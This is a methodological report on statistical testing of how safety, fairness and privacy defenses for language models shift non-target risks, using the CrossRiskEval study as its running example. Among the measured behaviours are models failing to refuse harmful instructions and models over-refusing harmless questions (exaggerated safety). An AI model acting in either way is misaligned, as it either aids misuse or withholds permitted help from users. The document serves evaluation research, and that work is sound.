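# Testing whether defenses change model behavior: relative change, significance and multiple comparisons

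## What is being tested, and the study used as the running example

A language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text, can produce unwanted output, such as instructions for a crime, a private email address from its training data, or an endorsement of a stereotype. Here, a defense is a change that developers make to the model itself to try to reduce a stated risk. Examples are preference training, which teaches the model to favor some answers over others; unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge; and editing, which directly alters selected parameters. The base model is the model before the change, and the defended model is the model after it.

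A model uses the same parameters for every task, so a defense against harmful answers may also raise or lower privacy leakage or bias. To detect these changes, an evaluator needs a score for each kind of unwanted behavior, called a risk metric, where higher values are always worse. The target risk is the one the defense was built to reduce, and any other measured risk is a non-target risk. A comparison consists of one base model and its defended version, scored on one risk metric. The base model's score is the baseline.

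Testing six defenses on three base models gives 18 defended models, and measuring six non-target metrics on each gives 108 comparisons. Some scores will differ between a defended model and its base model by chance alone, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and any set of test prompts is only a sample.

Researchers knew of side effects like these before they studied them in language models. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security, collects cases mainly from classifiers, which assign inputs to categories. For example, adversarial training trains a classifier on deliberately altered inputs so that small alterations no longer fool it. This also makes the classifier more vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular person's record was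 in the training data.

The survey's proposed explanation is based on overfitting, where a model does well on its training data and worse on new data, and on memorization of single records. Membership inference works because a model behaves differently on records it has trained on, so a defense that increases this difference helps the attacker. Differentially private training reduces the difference by adding noise so that no single record has much influence. Duddu and colleagues used the framework to predict two interactions that nobody had examined, and their experiments supported both predictions. The explanation may apply only partly to language models, because the survey describes generative models as having low overfitting, which leaves memorization as the main factor. A plausible mechanism can suggest which risks to check, but measurement is needed to determine whether a given risk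 changed in a given model.

### Statistical terms, with a refusal-rate example

Suppose a developer applies a privacy defense, and an evaluator wants to know whether the defended model still refuses harmful requests. The evaluator draws 200 harmful requests at random for the base model and another 200 for the defended model. The base model refuses 140 of its requests and the defended model refuses 120, so the refusal rate falls from 70% to 60%. The risk metric is the share of harmful requests *not* refused, and it rises from 30% to 40%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

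The effect size is the magnitude of the change. Here it is 10 percentage points, or 33% of the baseline. Some authors reserve the term for a difference divided by a standard deviation, but the broader meaning is also common.

A different draw of 200 requests would have produced somewhat different rates. The standard error measures this variation: it is the standard deviation that an estimate would have if the evaluator repeated the whole sampling procedure many times. For the difference between two independent rates, the usual estimate is

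standard error = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of requests. With 0.30, 0.40 and 200 requests each, the standard error is 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 0.7 to 19.3 points. The 95% means that if the evaluator repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

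The null hypothesis is the claim under test, usually that there is no difference. In the example, it is that both models would fail to refuse the same share of harmful requests if the evaluator could try all of them. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one, assuming the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions are true. The observed difference is 2.1 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 3.5% of the time, so p = 0.035. This test is two-sided because it counts both directions. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p falls below a threshold they fixed in advance, most often 0.05.

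A p-value of 0.035 does not mean the null hypothesis has a 3.5% chance of being true. A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the effect size, so it does not measure how much the risk changed. The table shows the same calculation for three sample sizes.

| Requests per model | Share not refused, base → defended | Change (points) | 95% confidence interval (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
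| 50 | 30% → 40% | +10 | −8.6 to +28.6 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 30% → 40% | +10 | +0.7 to +19.3 | 0.035 |
| 20,000 | 30% → 31% | +1 | +0.1 to +1.9 | 0.03 |

With 50 requests per model, a rise of 10 points is not significant, but the defense could still be harmful because the confidence interval includes a rise of more than 28 points. With 20,000 requests, a rise of one point is significant, though it may be too small to matter. An evaluator therefore needs the effect size and its uncertainty as well as the test result.

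Most papers that introduce benchmarks for language models don't report uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 such papers from six leading conferences, with 29 experts coding how each benchmark worked. Only 16.0% of the papers, or about 71, used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. A paper that reported error bars but ran no statistical test would count toward that figure, so the share that ran a test is at most 16.0% and possibly much lower. The figure is also approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same 46 papers (an average kappa of 0.524 over all the categorical questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review stops at 2024 and covers new benchmarks, not evaluations of defenses, where practice may be better or worse.

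### The design of CrossRiskEval

The running example is CrossRiskEval, an evaluation of defenses that does test its comparisons. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) built it in *From Defender to Devil?* to find out how a defense against one risk affects others. It is a convenient example because the paper reports the mean and standard deviation behind its percentages, so readers can redo much of the arithmetic and try other ways of expressing the same changes.

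CrossRiskEval has nine risk metrics, three in each of three categories:

- **Safety.** *Toxicity* is the average score that Perspective API, an automated rating service, gives to the model's responses. *Misuse* is the share of harmful instructions that the model does not refuse. *Exaggerated safety* covers excessive defensiveness.
- **Fairness.** *Bias recognition*, *bias agreement* and *bias query* concern how the model identifies stereotypes, whether it goes along with them, and how it responds to direct questions that invite bias.
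- **Privacy.** *Privacy agreement* measures how far the model departs from human judgments about privacy-sensitive situations. *Privacy query* is the share of direct requests for private information that the model does not refuse. *Privacy leakage* is the share of attempts in which the model produces a real email address from the Enron corpus, a public collection of corporate email.

These metrics are measured differently. For misuse and privacy query, the judge, which labels whether a response counts as unwanted behavior, is a trained classifier that detects explicit refusals. For privacy leakage, the evaluators instead check for an exact match with the true address. For privacy agreement, they convert the correlation ρ between the model's answers and the human consensus to a risk score, (1 − ρ)/2, which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect disagreement. A score of 0.30 therefore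 means that the model failed 30% of the time for misuse, but not for privacy agreement.

The authors applied these metrics to two groups of defended models. They made the 18 models in the first group themselves, by applying six defenses to each of three base models: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. Two of the defenses target each category of risk:

| Target | Defense | How it changes the model |
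|---|---|---|
| Safety | Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Trains on pairs of answers, favoring the safe one |
| Safety | Safe Unlearning | Fine-tunes on a small set of harmful questions to remove unsafe knowledge |
| Fairness | Unbias | Unlearns stereotypical associations |
| Fairness | Task Vector | Counteracts a parameter change associated with bias |
| Privacy | Negative preference optimization (NPO) | Lowers the probability of the text to be forgotten |
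| Privacy | Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) | Pushes the model's internal activations on that text toward a random target |

A defended model entered the analysis only if it reduced its target risk about as much as the original paper on that defense had reported. The researchers made this selection without using the non-target scores. Choosing models by their side effects would have biased the results. The researchers also checked general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving, and the largest drop was 2.4 percentage points. A collapse in general ability is therefore unlikely to explain the changes in risk, at least for the abilities that MMLU covers.

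The second group consists of 14 defended models that the defenses' developers had already released publicly. They include Beaver-7B, made with a form of preference training, and DAMA-13B, a version of Llama 2 edited to reduce gender stereotypes. Testing these models helps rule out that the side effects come from how Meng, Cong and colleagues implemented the defenses. The models are less suitable for ranking the defenses because their base models and training settings also differ.

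For each comparison, the authors ran the base model and the defended model five times. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one run, and each base run shared its seed and its prompts with one defended run. This produced five matched pairs of scores. The authors expressed the change as a relative change rate (RCR):

RCR = (mean defended score − mean base score) / max(mean base score, 0.001) × 100%.

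The 0.001 in the denominator prevents division by zero when the base model never shows the unwanted behavior. A small baseline can still produce a very large percentage, so the paper recommends reading RCR together with the absolute change.

The study then applied a two-sided paired t-test with a significance threshold of 0.05. This test takes the difference within each of the five pairs, divides the average difference by its standard error, and compares the result with the values that chance would produce if the true average difference were zero. The procedure varies the seed rather than the requests, which varied in the refusal-rate example, so the test compares the change with the randomness of text generation.

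Each comparison receives one of three labels. A *Conflict* is a significant increase in a non-target risk, a *Synergy* is a significant decrease, and any other result is *Inconclusive*. Parts of the paper call the last label *Neutral*, but "inconclusive" is the better word, since a test can fail to reach significance because there is too little data, as the refusal-rate example shows.

Misuse is one of the non-target risks for NPO, a privacy defense. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the mean share of harmful instructions not refused rose from 0.3712 before the defense to 0.5020 after it. This is an absolute change of 13.1 percentage points and an RCR of +35.2%, and it is labeled a Conflict. RMU, the other privacy defense, reduced misuse on the same base model by 8.4%, which is labeled a Synergy. The two defenses have the same purpose but moved the same non-target risk in opposite directions, so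 an evaluator could not have inferred either result from the purpose alone.

### What the study found overall

Each defended model has six non-target metrics, which gives 108 comparisons in the first group and 84 in the second. The authors set aside comparisons with a mean baseline of at most 0.05 and an absolute change below 0.05, because percentage changes are not very informative in these cases. For example, bias query for RMU on Gemma-2-2B-it rises by 200%, but only from 0.0021 to 0.0063. The last column below gives totals for the two groups. The authors print only one of these totals, the 32 defended models.

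| | Models made by the authors | Models released by others | Both groups (own arithmetic, except the 32 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended models | 18 | 14 | 32 |
| Comparisons | 108 | 84 | 192 |
| Set aside for low baselines | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| Retained | 97 | 69 | 166 |
| Significant | 79 (81.4%) | 49 (71.0%) | 128 (77.1%) |
| Increases (Conflict) | 42 | 41 | 83 |
| Decreases (Synergy) | 37 | 8 | 45 |

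(At one point the paper gives 73 retained comparisons for the released models. That is a slip, since 84 minus 15 is 69, and the authors use 69 for their percentages.)

All 32 defended models had at least one significant change in a non-target risk, and 29 had at least one significant increase. Increases and decreases were almost balanced among the models that the authors made, but increases were about five times as frequent as decreases among the released models. The released models therefore account for much of the overall imbalance of 83 increases to 45 decreases.

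The effect on other risks also varied with the risk a defense targeted. Among the authors' own models, fairness defenses produced 22 significant increases and 8 decreases in other risks, safety defenses produced 9 increases and 17 decreases, and privacy defenses produced 11 and 12. These tendencies do not determine the effect on a particular model. DPO for safety raised the privacy agreement score by 28.3% on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct but lowered it by 8.9% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 3.3% on Gemma-2-2B-it.

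Meng, Cong and colleagues mention no correction for the number of tests, and with so many comparisons at a threshold of 0.05, these counts probably include some false positives. The models are also small, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and come from families such as Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The results do not describe the frontier models of 2026 or show how the share of significant changes would differ at that scale.

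### Defenses applied in sequence

CrossRiskEval applies one defense to one base model, and the evaluator asks whether that defense raised some other risk. In practice, a developer may add a second defense months after the first, for example when a model with safety training must forget someone's personal data. The evaluator then asks whether the second defense undid protection from the first. Aalto University (2026), in an overview of its own group's research, lists conflicts among defenses separately from the effect of one defense on unrelated risks.

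In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this case with six defenses on six models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. They applied the defenses in ordered pairs, with each defense in a pair targeting a different risk, for a total of 144 sequences. Their main measure is the share of the first defense's gain that the second defense reverses. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for example, DPO lowered the rate of harmful responses to 46.7%, and applying NPO afterwards raised it to 51.0%, reversing 22.8% of DPO's gain.

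Meng, Chen and colleagues reported in their May 2026 abstract that 38.9% of the sequences worsened the risk that the first defense had reduced. In the revised paper, they count 57 conflicts in 144 sequences (39.6%) and also require that the second defense reduce its own target risk. Order made a large difference, with conflicts in 30 of the 48 sequences that began with a fairness defense, 18 of the 48 that began with a safety defense, and 9 of the 48 that began with a privacy defense.

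The count uses a weaker criterion than CrossRiskEval's t-test, because any increase in the first risk qualifies, however small. One of the nine privacy-first conflicts is a sequence on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in which DPO reversed 0.04% of the gain from NPO. The authors trained each sequence only once, and they describe their counts as a record of the observed runs, not as an estimate of how often the same defenses would conflict if retrained.

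## Measuring the size of a change

An evaluator can measure the change between two scores in several ways, and the choice affects which changes look large. Let *b* be the base model's mean score on a risk metric and *d* the defended model's mean score. The table gives five measures of the change in misuse for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct before and after NPO, a comparison from the previous section. Misuse is the share of harmful instructions the model does not refuse. Meng, Cong and colleagues report the two means and the RCR. The other values are this report's own calculations from those means. All ratios, counts and correlations below that come from their data are also this report's calculations.

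| Measure | Formula | Value for no change | Misuse, 0.3712 → 0.5020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | *d* − *b* | 0 | +13.1 points |
| Relative change rate (RCR) | (*d* − *b*) / max(*b*, 0.001) × 100% | 0% | +35.2% |
| Risk ratio | *d* / *b* | 1 | 1.35 |
| Log ratio | ln(*d* / *b*) | 0 | +0.30 |
| Odds ratio | [*d* / (1 − *d*)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)] | 1 | 1.71 |

The absolute change shows how many more unwanted responses to expect, here about 131 more for every 1,000 harmful instructions. It is usually the best guide to practical consequences when the metric is a rate and the prompts resemble real use. But it can hide a large proportional change, because a rise of one percentage point doubles a failure rate of 1% but barely changes a rate of 50%.

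The risk ratio is the defended model's score divided by the baseline score. Here it is 1.35, so the defended model fails 1.35 times as often as the baseline. When the baseline is at least 0.001, RCR is the risk ratio minus 1, written as a percentage. Both are useful for measuring how much of an existing problem a defense removed or added. Most of the faults of RCR described below therefore apply to ratios in general.

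The log ratio is the natural logarithm of the risk ratio. It is positive for increases and negative for decreases, and for small changes it is close to the percentage change (a 5% rise has a log ratio of 0.049). Large values are harder to interpret, and the log ratio is undefined when either score is zero.

The odds of a failure are the number of failures per success. In the example they rise from 0.59 to 1.01, so the odds ratio is 1.71. Unlike the other ratios, the odds ratio treats failures and successes symmetrically. The usual mistake is to read it as a risk ratio and conclude that failures rose by 71%, when they rose by 35%. The two ratios are almost equal when failures are rare and differ more as failures become common.

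### Small baselines and the denominator floor

The bias query metric is the share of stereotype-inviting questions that the model does not refuse to answer. On Gemma-2-2B-it, the safety defense DPO raised this score from 0.0021 to 0.0042, an RCR of +100%. The questions come from *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of 939 prompts that a responsible model should not simply answer, 95 of which are listed under social stereotypes and unfair discrimination.

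A test set of 95 prompts fits the printed scores exactly. Five runs give 475 responses, and 1/475 is 0.0021 while 2/475 is 0.0042. The printed standard deviations across runs, 0.0047 and 0.0094, also match one unrefused prompt in a single run and two in the same run. The "+100%" is almost certainly one additional unrefused response out of 475.

With a baseline of one unrefused response, the smallest possible increase is +100%. Meng, Cong and colleagues label this comparison Inconclusive and leave it out of their totals, so it does not distort their main findings. A reader who saw only the percentage could not tell this increase from a doubling from 20% to 40%.

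Meng, Cong and colleagues set the denominator floor at 0.001 because it is below the smallest nonzero baseline in their data, so it affects only baselines of zero. When the baseline is zero, the size of the percentage depends on the floor. A Llama 2 chat model called Llama2_newsqa had a bias query score of 0.000, and PO, a version of it defended with unlearning, scored 0.103. The RCR is 0.103/0.001, or +10,300%. A floor of 0.01 would give +1,030%, and a floor of 0.0001 would give +103,000%. The paper's main tables show any change beyond 200% only as ">200".

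The underlying change is real and large, because the model went from refusing every question to no longer refusing about one in ten. GA, another unlearning defense on the same base model, moved the score from 0.000 to 0.002, which is consistent with one unrefused response in 475. Its RCR is about +210%, so the table also lists it as ">200". The absolute changes distinguish the two cases, at 10.3 points for the first and 0.2 points for GA.

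Small baselines also affect how reductions compare. DPO lowered privacy query, the share of requests for private information that the model does not refuse, on both Llama models:

| Base model | Privacy query, base → defended | RCR | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.0500 → 0.0029 | −94.2% | −4.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.4621 → 0.2321 | −49.8% | −23.0 points |

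DPO's percentage reduction in failures was almost twice as large on the smaller model, but it prevented failures on about five times as many requests on the larger one. The percentage reduction is more useful for judging whether DPO nearly eliminates a problem, and the change in percentage points is more useful for estimating how many disclosures it would prevent. With the same number of prompts, a low baseline makes the change in percentage points more precise but the percentage reduction less precise, so the number of prompts a study needs depends partly on which measure it uses.

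### Why increases and decreases do not cancel

A score that rises from 0.10 to 0.20 has an RCR of +100%. If it then falls back to 0.10, the RCR is −50%. The score ends where it began, but the two RCRs average +25% because each step has a different denominator. A decrease cannot exceed 100%, but an increase has no fixed limit when the baseline is small, so an average of percentages tends to lean toward increases.

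The log ratios of the same two steps are +0.693 and −0.693, which sum to zero. Törnqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980) showed in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?* that the log ratio is the only measure that is consistent in this way and also agrees with ordinary percentages for small changes. They were writing about economics, where a price rise from 200 to 250 is 25% but a fall from 250 back to 200 is 20%.

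They start with an indicator of relative change from *x* to *y*, where both numbers are positive. It must be zero when *x* and *y* are equal, positive when *y* is larger and negative when *y* is smaller, and it must increase continuously with *y*. Multiplying both numbers by the same positive constant, as in a switch from inches to centimeters, must not change its value. Multiplying both by 1/*x* gives 1 and *y*/*x*, so the indicator can depend only on the ratio and can be written as *H*(*y*/*x*).

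Next comes the requirement that successive changes add up. If a quantity goes from *x* to *y* and then to *z*, the total change should be the sum of the two steps:

*H*(*z*/*x*) = *H*(*y*/*x*) + *H*(*z*/*y*).

With *p* = *y*/*x* and *q* = *z*/*y*, this becomes *H*(*pq*) = *H*(*p*) + *H*(*q*). The only continuous functions that turn multiplication into addition like this are multiples of the logarithm. If the indicator must also match the ordinary relative change when changes are very small, *H* is the natural logarithm.

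Other measures are symmetric but not additive. One divides the change by the average of the two scores, so going from 0.10 to 0.20 is +67% and the return is −67%. With this measure, the changes from 0.10 to 0.20 and from 0.20 to 0.40 sum to +133%, but the change calculated directly from 0.10 to 0.40 is +120%. Log ratios are additive, at 0.693 for each doubling and 1.386 for both. Additivity is convenient when a developer applies one defense after another and an evaluator wants to divide the total change between them.

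The log ratio has a serious weakness for risk scores close to zero, although Törnqvist and colleagues hoped that logarithmic percentages would gradually replace ordinary ones. When log ratios are averaged, a small drop towards zero can outweigh a larger rise. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the baseline score for privacy query is 0.0500. DPO lowered it to 0.0029 (a log ratio of −2.85), and Task Vector, a fairness defense, raised it to 0.1993 (+1.38). The average log ratio is −0.73, which corresponds to a score of about half the baseline, but the average of the two defended scores is 0.101, twice the baseline.

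Both averages are valid. They differ because the log ratio counts a seventeenfold reduction as larger than a fourfold increase. But that reduction depends on very few responses. The DPO score is 0.0029, and its standard deviation across runs is about as large, at 0.0030. If the score had been 0.0058, or 0.3 percentage points higher, the average log ratio would have corresponded to a fall of about a third instead of a half. Log ratios make increases and decreases comparable, but they also give small scores more influence over the average.

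### Counting failures or counting successes

Suppose the share of harmful requests that a model refuses falls from 98% to 96%. That is a decrease of about 2%, but the share it does not refuse has risen by 100%, from 2% to 4%. An evaluator who wanted a defense to look harmless could report only the 2% decrease. Log ratios have the same problem, since they are −0.02 for refusals and +0.69 for non-refusals.

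The absolute change is 2 points whether we count refusals or non-refusals, and only its sign differs. The odds ratio is (4/96)/(2/98), or 2.04, for non-refusal and the inverse, 0.49, for refusal, so on a logarithmic scale it also differs only in sign.

CrossRiskEval orients every metric so that higher is worse, which prevents arbitrary switching within a metric. It cannot make percentages comparable when two metrics count opposite outcomes. The same refusal classifier supplies the misuse score, where a refusal is good, and the exaggerated safety score, where a refusal of a harmless question is bad. NPO made Gemma-2-2B-it refuse more of both kinds of prompt:

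| Prompts | Refusal rate, base → defended | Absolute change | RCR as the study scores it | Odds ratio for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions (misuse) | 81.0% → 84.0% | +3.0 points | −15.5% | 1.23 |
| Harmless questions (exaggerated safety) | 47.8% → 52.2% | +4.4 points | +9.2% | 1.19 |

The benefit looks larger than the cost when measured by RCR, but smaller when measured by absolute change. If the study had scored misuse by refusals, the benefit would have been an improvement of 3.6%. A simpler description, based on the odds ratios, is that NPO raised the odds of a refusal by roughly a fifth on both sets of prompts. That would fit a general tendency to refuse more, although two metrics on one model are not enough to establish it.

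RCR can also make a large change look small when the baseline is high. A rate cannot exceed 100%, so RCR cannot exceed (1 − *b*)/*b*. With a baseline of 2% the maximum is +4,900%, and with a baseline of 69% it is about +45%. DAMA-7B, a model edited to reduce gender stereotypes, failed to refuse 91.5% of harmful instructions, compared with 69.1% for its base model. Its RCR is only +32.4%, similar to the +35.2% for NPO at the start of this section. But the share of instructions refused fell from 30.9% to 8.5%, a drop of nearly three-quarters. The odds ratio is 4.8 for DAMA-7B and 1.71 for NPO.

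The odds ratio is therefore a reasonable choice for comparing rates that range from very low to very high. It doesn't suit metrics that aren't proportions, such as an average toxicity rating, and it fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%.

### Scores without a natural zero

A percentage change has a clear meaning only if zero on the scale means that none of the quantity is present. Celsius and Fahrenheit don't meet this condition, so the same rise in temperature is 100% when measured from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius but 36% when measured from 50 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Törnqvist and colleagues limit their argument to ratio scales, where changing the unit multiplies every value by a constant and so leaves zero unchanged.

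Misuse and privacy leakage meet this condition because they are shares of responses. Privacy agreement is less clear. Its risk score is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation with human judgments, so the reference point could be either a risk score of zero, which means perfect correlation, or a ρ of zero, which means no correlation.

The relative change depends heavily on whether it is calculated from the risk score or from the underlying correlation. Unbias, a fairness defense, raised the privacy agreement score of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 0.3211 to 0.4358, a 35.7% increase in the risk score. Converting both scores back to correlations with ρ = 1 − 2 × score gives a drop from 0.358 to 0.128, a decrease of 64%.

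The percentage can even have a misleading sign. Llama-2-7b had a risk score of 0.536, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.072, and DAMA-7B had a score of 0.598, which corresponds to −0.196. The risk score rose by 11.6%, meaning that the model agreed less with people. The same formula applied to the correlation gives +172%, which looks like a large improvement but is positive only because the numerator and denominator are both negative.

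Absolute changes avoid the problem, because moving the zero point adds the same constant to both scores, and subtraction cancels it. For Unbias, the most informative statement is that the correlation with human judgments fell by 0.23, from 0.36 to 0.13. The odds ratio does not apply here because the risk score, although it lies between 0 and 1, is not a proportion and so has no odds.

### A confidence interval for a ratio

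A percentage change divides by the baseline, which is itself an estimate. On Gemma-2-2B-it, the baseline for privacy leakage was 0.5196 with a standard deviation of 0.2562 over five runs, which gives a standard error of 0.115. Unbias raised the score to 0.6325, an RCR of +21.7%. With the same defended score, the RCR would have been +56% if the baseline had been one standard error lower, and about zero if it had been one standard error higher. An RCR therefore needs an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both scores.

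For rates, the usual method works on the log scale. Let the base model fail on *x*₁ of *n*₁ prompts and the defended model on *x*₂ of *n*₂, so that the rates are *p*₁ = *x*₁/*n*₁ and *p*₂ = *x*₂/*n*₂. The log ratio is ln *p*₂ − ln *p*₁. When a quantity changes by a small amount, its logarithm changes by about that amount divided by the quantity. The standard error of ln *p* is therefore about the standard error of *p* divided by *p*. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is

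[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] / *p*² = (1 − *p*)/(*np*) = 1/*x* − 1/*n*.

If the two samples are independent, their variances add:

standard error of the log ratio = √(1/*x*₁ − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*x*₂ − 1/*n*₂).

Take an invented example in which the base model fails on 40 of 200 prompts and the defended model on 60 of another 200. The calculation has four steps:

1. The ratio is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and its logarithm is 0.405.
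2. The standard error is √(1/40 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/200) = 0.178.
3. The 95% interval for the log ratio is 0.405 ± 1.96 × 0.178, or 0.057 to 0.754.
4. Reversing the logarithm gives an interval for the ratio of about 1.06 to 2.13.

Expressed as RCR, the estimate is +50% and the interval runs from +6% to +113%. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, which is appropriate because a ratio cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit, while its logarithm can take any value. *Virtual reality perceptual training can improve the temporal discrimination ability of swinging*, a study of softball batting, gives the same reason for taking logarithms of its before-and-after ratios before assuming a normal distribution. An interval extending equally far in both directions from a ratio of 1.5 would run from 0.98 to 2.02, and would wrongly include a slight decrease.

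A small baseline makes the ratio imprecise because the term 1/*x*₁ in the formula is then large. It equals 1 when the base model fails only once. In the Gemma example, with one unrefused response in 475 before the defense and two after it, the ratio is 2 and its interval runs from about 0.18 to 22. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of 82% to a rise of more than 2,000%. This interval is itself rough, because the approximation is poor for such small counts and five answers to the same prompt are not independent.

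The formula fails when a count is zero. A common fix is to add 0.5 to every count of failures and successes. For Llama2_newsqa and PO, where the printed scores are consistent with 0 and 49 unrefused responses out of 475, this gives a ratio of 99. Adding 1 instead gives 50. The choice of constant determines the ratio, as the floor does in RCR, so an interval for the absolute change is more useful in these cases.

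#### When both models answer the same prompts

The formula assumes independent samples, meaning that one model's results carry no information about the other's. This is true if each model gets its own random draw of prompts. But evaluators usually give both models the same prompts, as CrossRiskEval does, and the two models often do badly on the same ones. Part of the variation between sets of prompts then affects both rates alike and cancels in the ratio. The formula ignores this, so its interval is usually too wide.

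Suppose that the two models in the invented example answered the same 200 prompts. Both fail on 35 of them, only the base model fails on 5, only the defended model fails on 25, and neither fails on the remaining 135. The totals are still 40 and 60. Resampling the prompts, a method known as the bootstrap, gives an interval that respects the pairing:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with replacement, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all.
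2. For each prompt drawn, keep the results of both models together.
3. Calculate the ratio of the two failure rates in the new sample.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios.

For yes-or-no results, the variance of the log ratio can also be estimated by dividing the number of prompts on which the models differ by the product of the two failure counts. Here it is 30/(40 × 60), which gives a standard error of 0.112 and an interval of 1.20 to 1.87, narrower than the 1.06 to 2.13 for independent samples. If the two models' failures were unrelated, both would fail on about 12 prompts and they would differ on 76. The standard error would then be 0.178, the same as for independent samples.

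Resampling also works for average ratings and for several responses per prompt, as long as all the responses to a prompt are kept together. It does not help when there are too few failures. In the Gemma example, only one of the 95 prompts produced a failure at baseline. About 37% of resamples would omit that prompt, so the baseline would be zero and the ratio could not be calculated.

### Percentages and the scores behind them

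Relative measures are useful because they allow comparison across scales. Meng, Cong and colleagues chose RCR because their metrics have different ranges and baselines, and they warn against comparing the absolute scores of different metrics. A one-point change in average toxicity is not equivalent to a one-point change in email leakage. Törnqvist and colleagues argue more generally that a relative change is a pure number, so it does not depend on the units. A common scale is almost indispensable for reading a table of 108 comparisons on nine metrics.

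Changes of the same percentage can differ in importance. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, NPO raised misuse by 35.2%, which means the model failed to refuse about 131 more instructions in every 1,000. Unbias raised the privacy agreement score by 35.7%, which means the correlation with human judgments fell from 0.36 to 0.13. Whether these changes are equally serious depends on how people use the model and what harm follows.

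*On Absolute and Relative Change* (2020) argues that both kinds of measure can fail when changes occur at different scales. It relaxes the conditions that Törnqvist and colleagues set so that it can build an indicator combining the two. Such an indicator may be useful for ranking, but a reader cannot recover two scores from one number.

The simpler solution is to print both scores beside the percentage, as in "misuse rose from 37.1% to 50.2% (+13.1 points, +35.2%)". A reader can calculate any of the five measures from the two scores, but can't calculate the absolute change or the odds ratio from the percentage alone. Counts of failures and prompts are better still, because they also allow an approximate interval. CrossRiskEval puts its percentages in the main tables and its raw means in an appendix. This gives a careful reader enough information, but it makes the percentages much easier to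 quote without their baselines.

Medical researchers have long debated percentage change because clinical trials often measure patients before and after treatment. *Analysis of data with dependent measures in clinical and experimental studies* notes that percentage changes tend to be larger when the baseline is smaller. In its example of obesity treatment, heavier patients lose more weight but a smaller percentage of it. A difference in average percentage change between groups can therefore partly reflect differences in their baselines.

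The usual recommendation is analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which predicts the final score from the baseline and the treatment together:

final score = α + β × baseline + τ × treatment + error.

Here treatment is 1 for patients who received it and 0 for the others, so τ is the estimated difference between treated and untreated patients who started at the same level. The analysis estimates β, the influence of the baseline, from the data, whereas comparing absolute changes is equivalent to fixing β at 1.

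*What Is the Numerical Nature of Pain Relief?* recommends this method over testing absolute or percentage changes. One reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be closer to average the next time, even without treatment. Another is that ANCOVA gives narrower intervals from the same number of patients. *In medical research, what appears to be intuitive and sensible* adds that researchers should adjust for the baseline even when the groups seem balanced at the start.

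Some researchers disagree about how to measure change in studies without random assignment. *Response Time Dynamics From Noncognitive Ordinal Ecological Momentary Assessment*, a study of depression in older people, uses the simple absolute change rather than percentages or ANCOVA. According to the paper, percentages adjust for baseline differences but are hard to interpret, and their skewed distributions can reduce statistical power. The paper also cites the risk that ANCOVA gives biased estimates when initial severity is related to the effect of treatment.

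This advice carries over to language models only in part. A trial may have hundreds of patients, each with a baseline and a final score. CrossRiskEval's own experiments test each defense on only three base models, too few to estimate β reliably. Regression to the mean is still a concern if an evaluator picks a base model because it scored badly in one small test, since its next score would probably be better even without a defense. Measuring the baseline again after choosing the model removes that source of error. An evaluator who tests two defenses on dozens of base models could use ANCOVA and would learn whether the effect is proportional to the baseline, as a single percentage for all the models would imply.

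## Choosing what to repeat: seeds, prompts and training runs

To judge whether a change is more than chance, an evaluator repeats the measurement and compares the change with the variation between repetitions. The test can account only for factors that vary between repetitions. If every repetition uses the same 200 prompts, the results don't show how much the change would differ with 200 different prompts.

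What to repeat therefore depends on the claim. Suppose an evaluator compares a base model with its defended version and finds that misuse has risen. That result could lead to any of three claims:

- These two checkpoints differ on these prompts. (A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's parameters.)
- These two checkpoints differ on prompts of this kind.
- This defense method raises misuse.

Repeated generation on fixed prompts is enough for the first claim. The second also needs a sample of prompts, and the third needs several training runs of the defense. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware, randomness in the environment and the evaluation procedure as further sources of variation.

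### Repeating the generation

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), and higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. Running the same prompts with several seeds shows how much the answers vary because of this randomness.

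Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this variation for refusals. He gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 1.0, the label changed between seeds for 12.6% to 23.6% of the requests, depending on the model.

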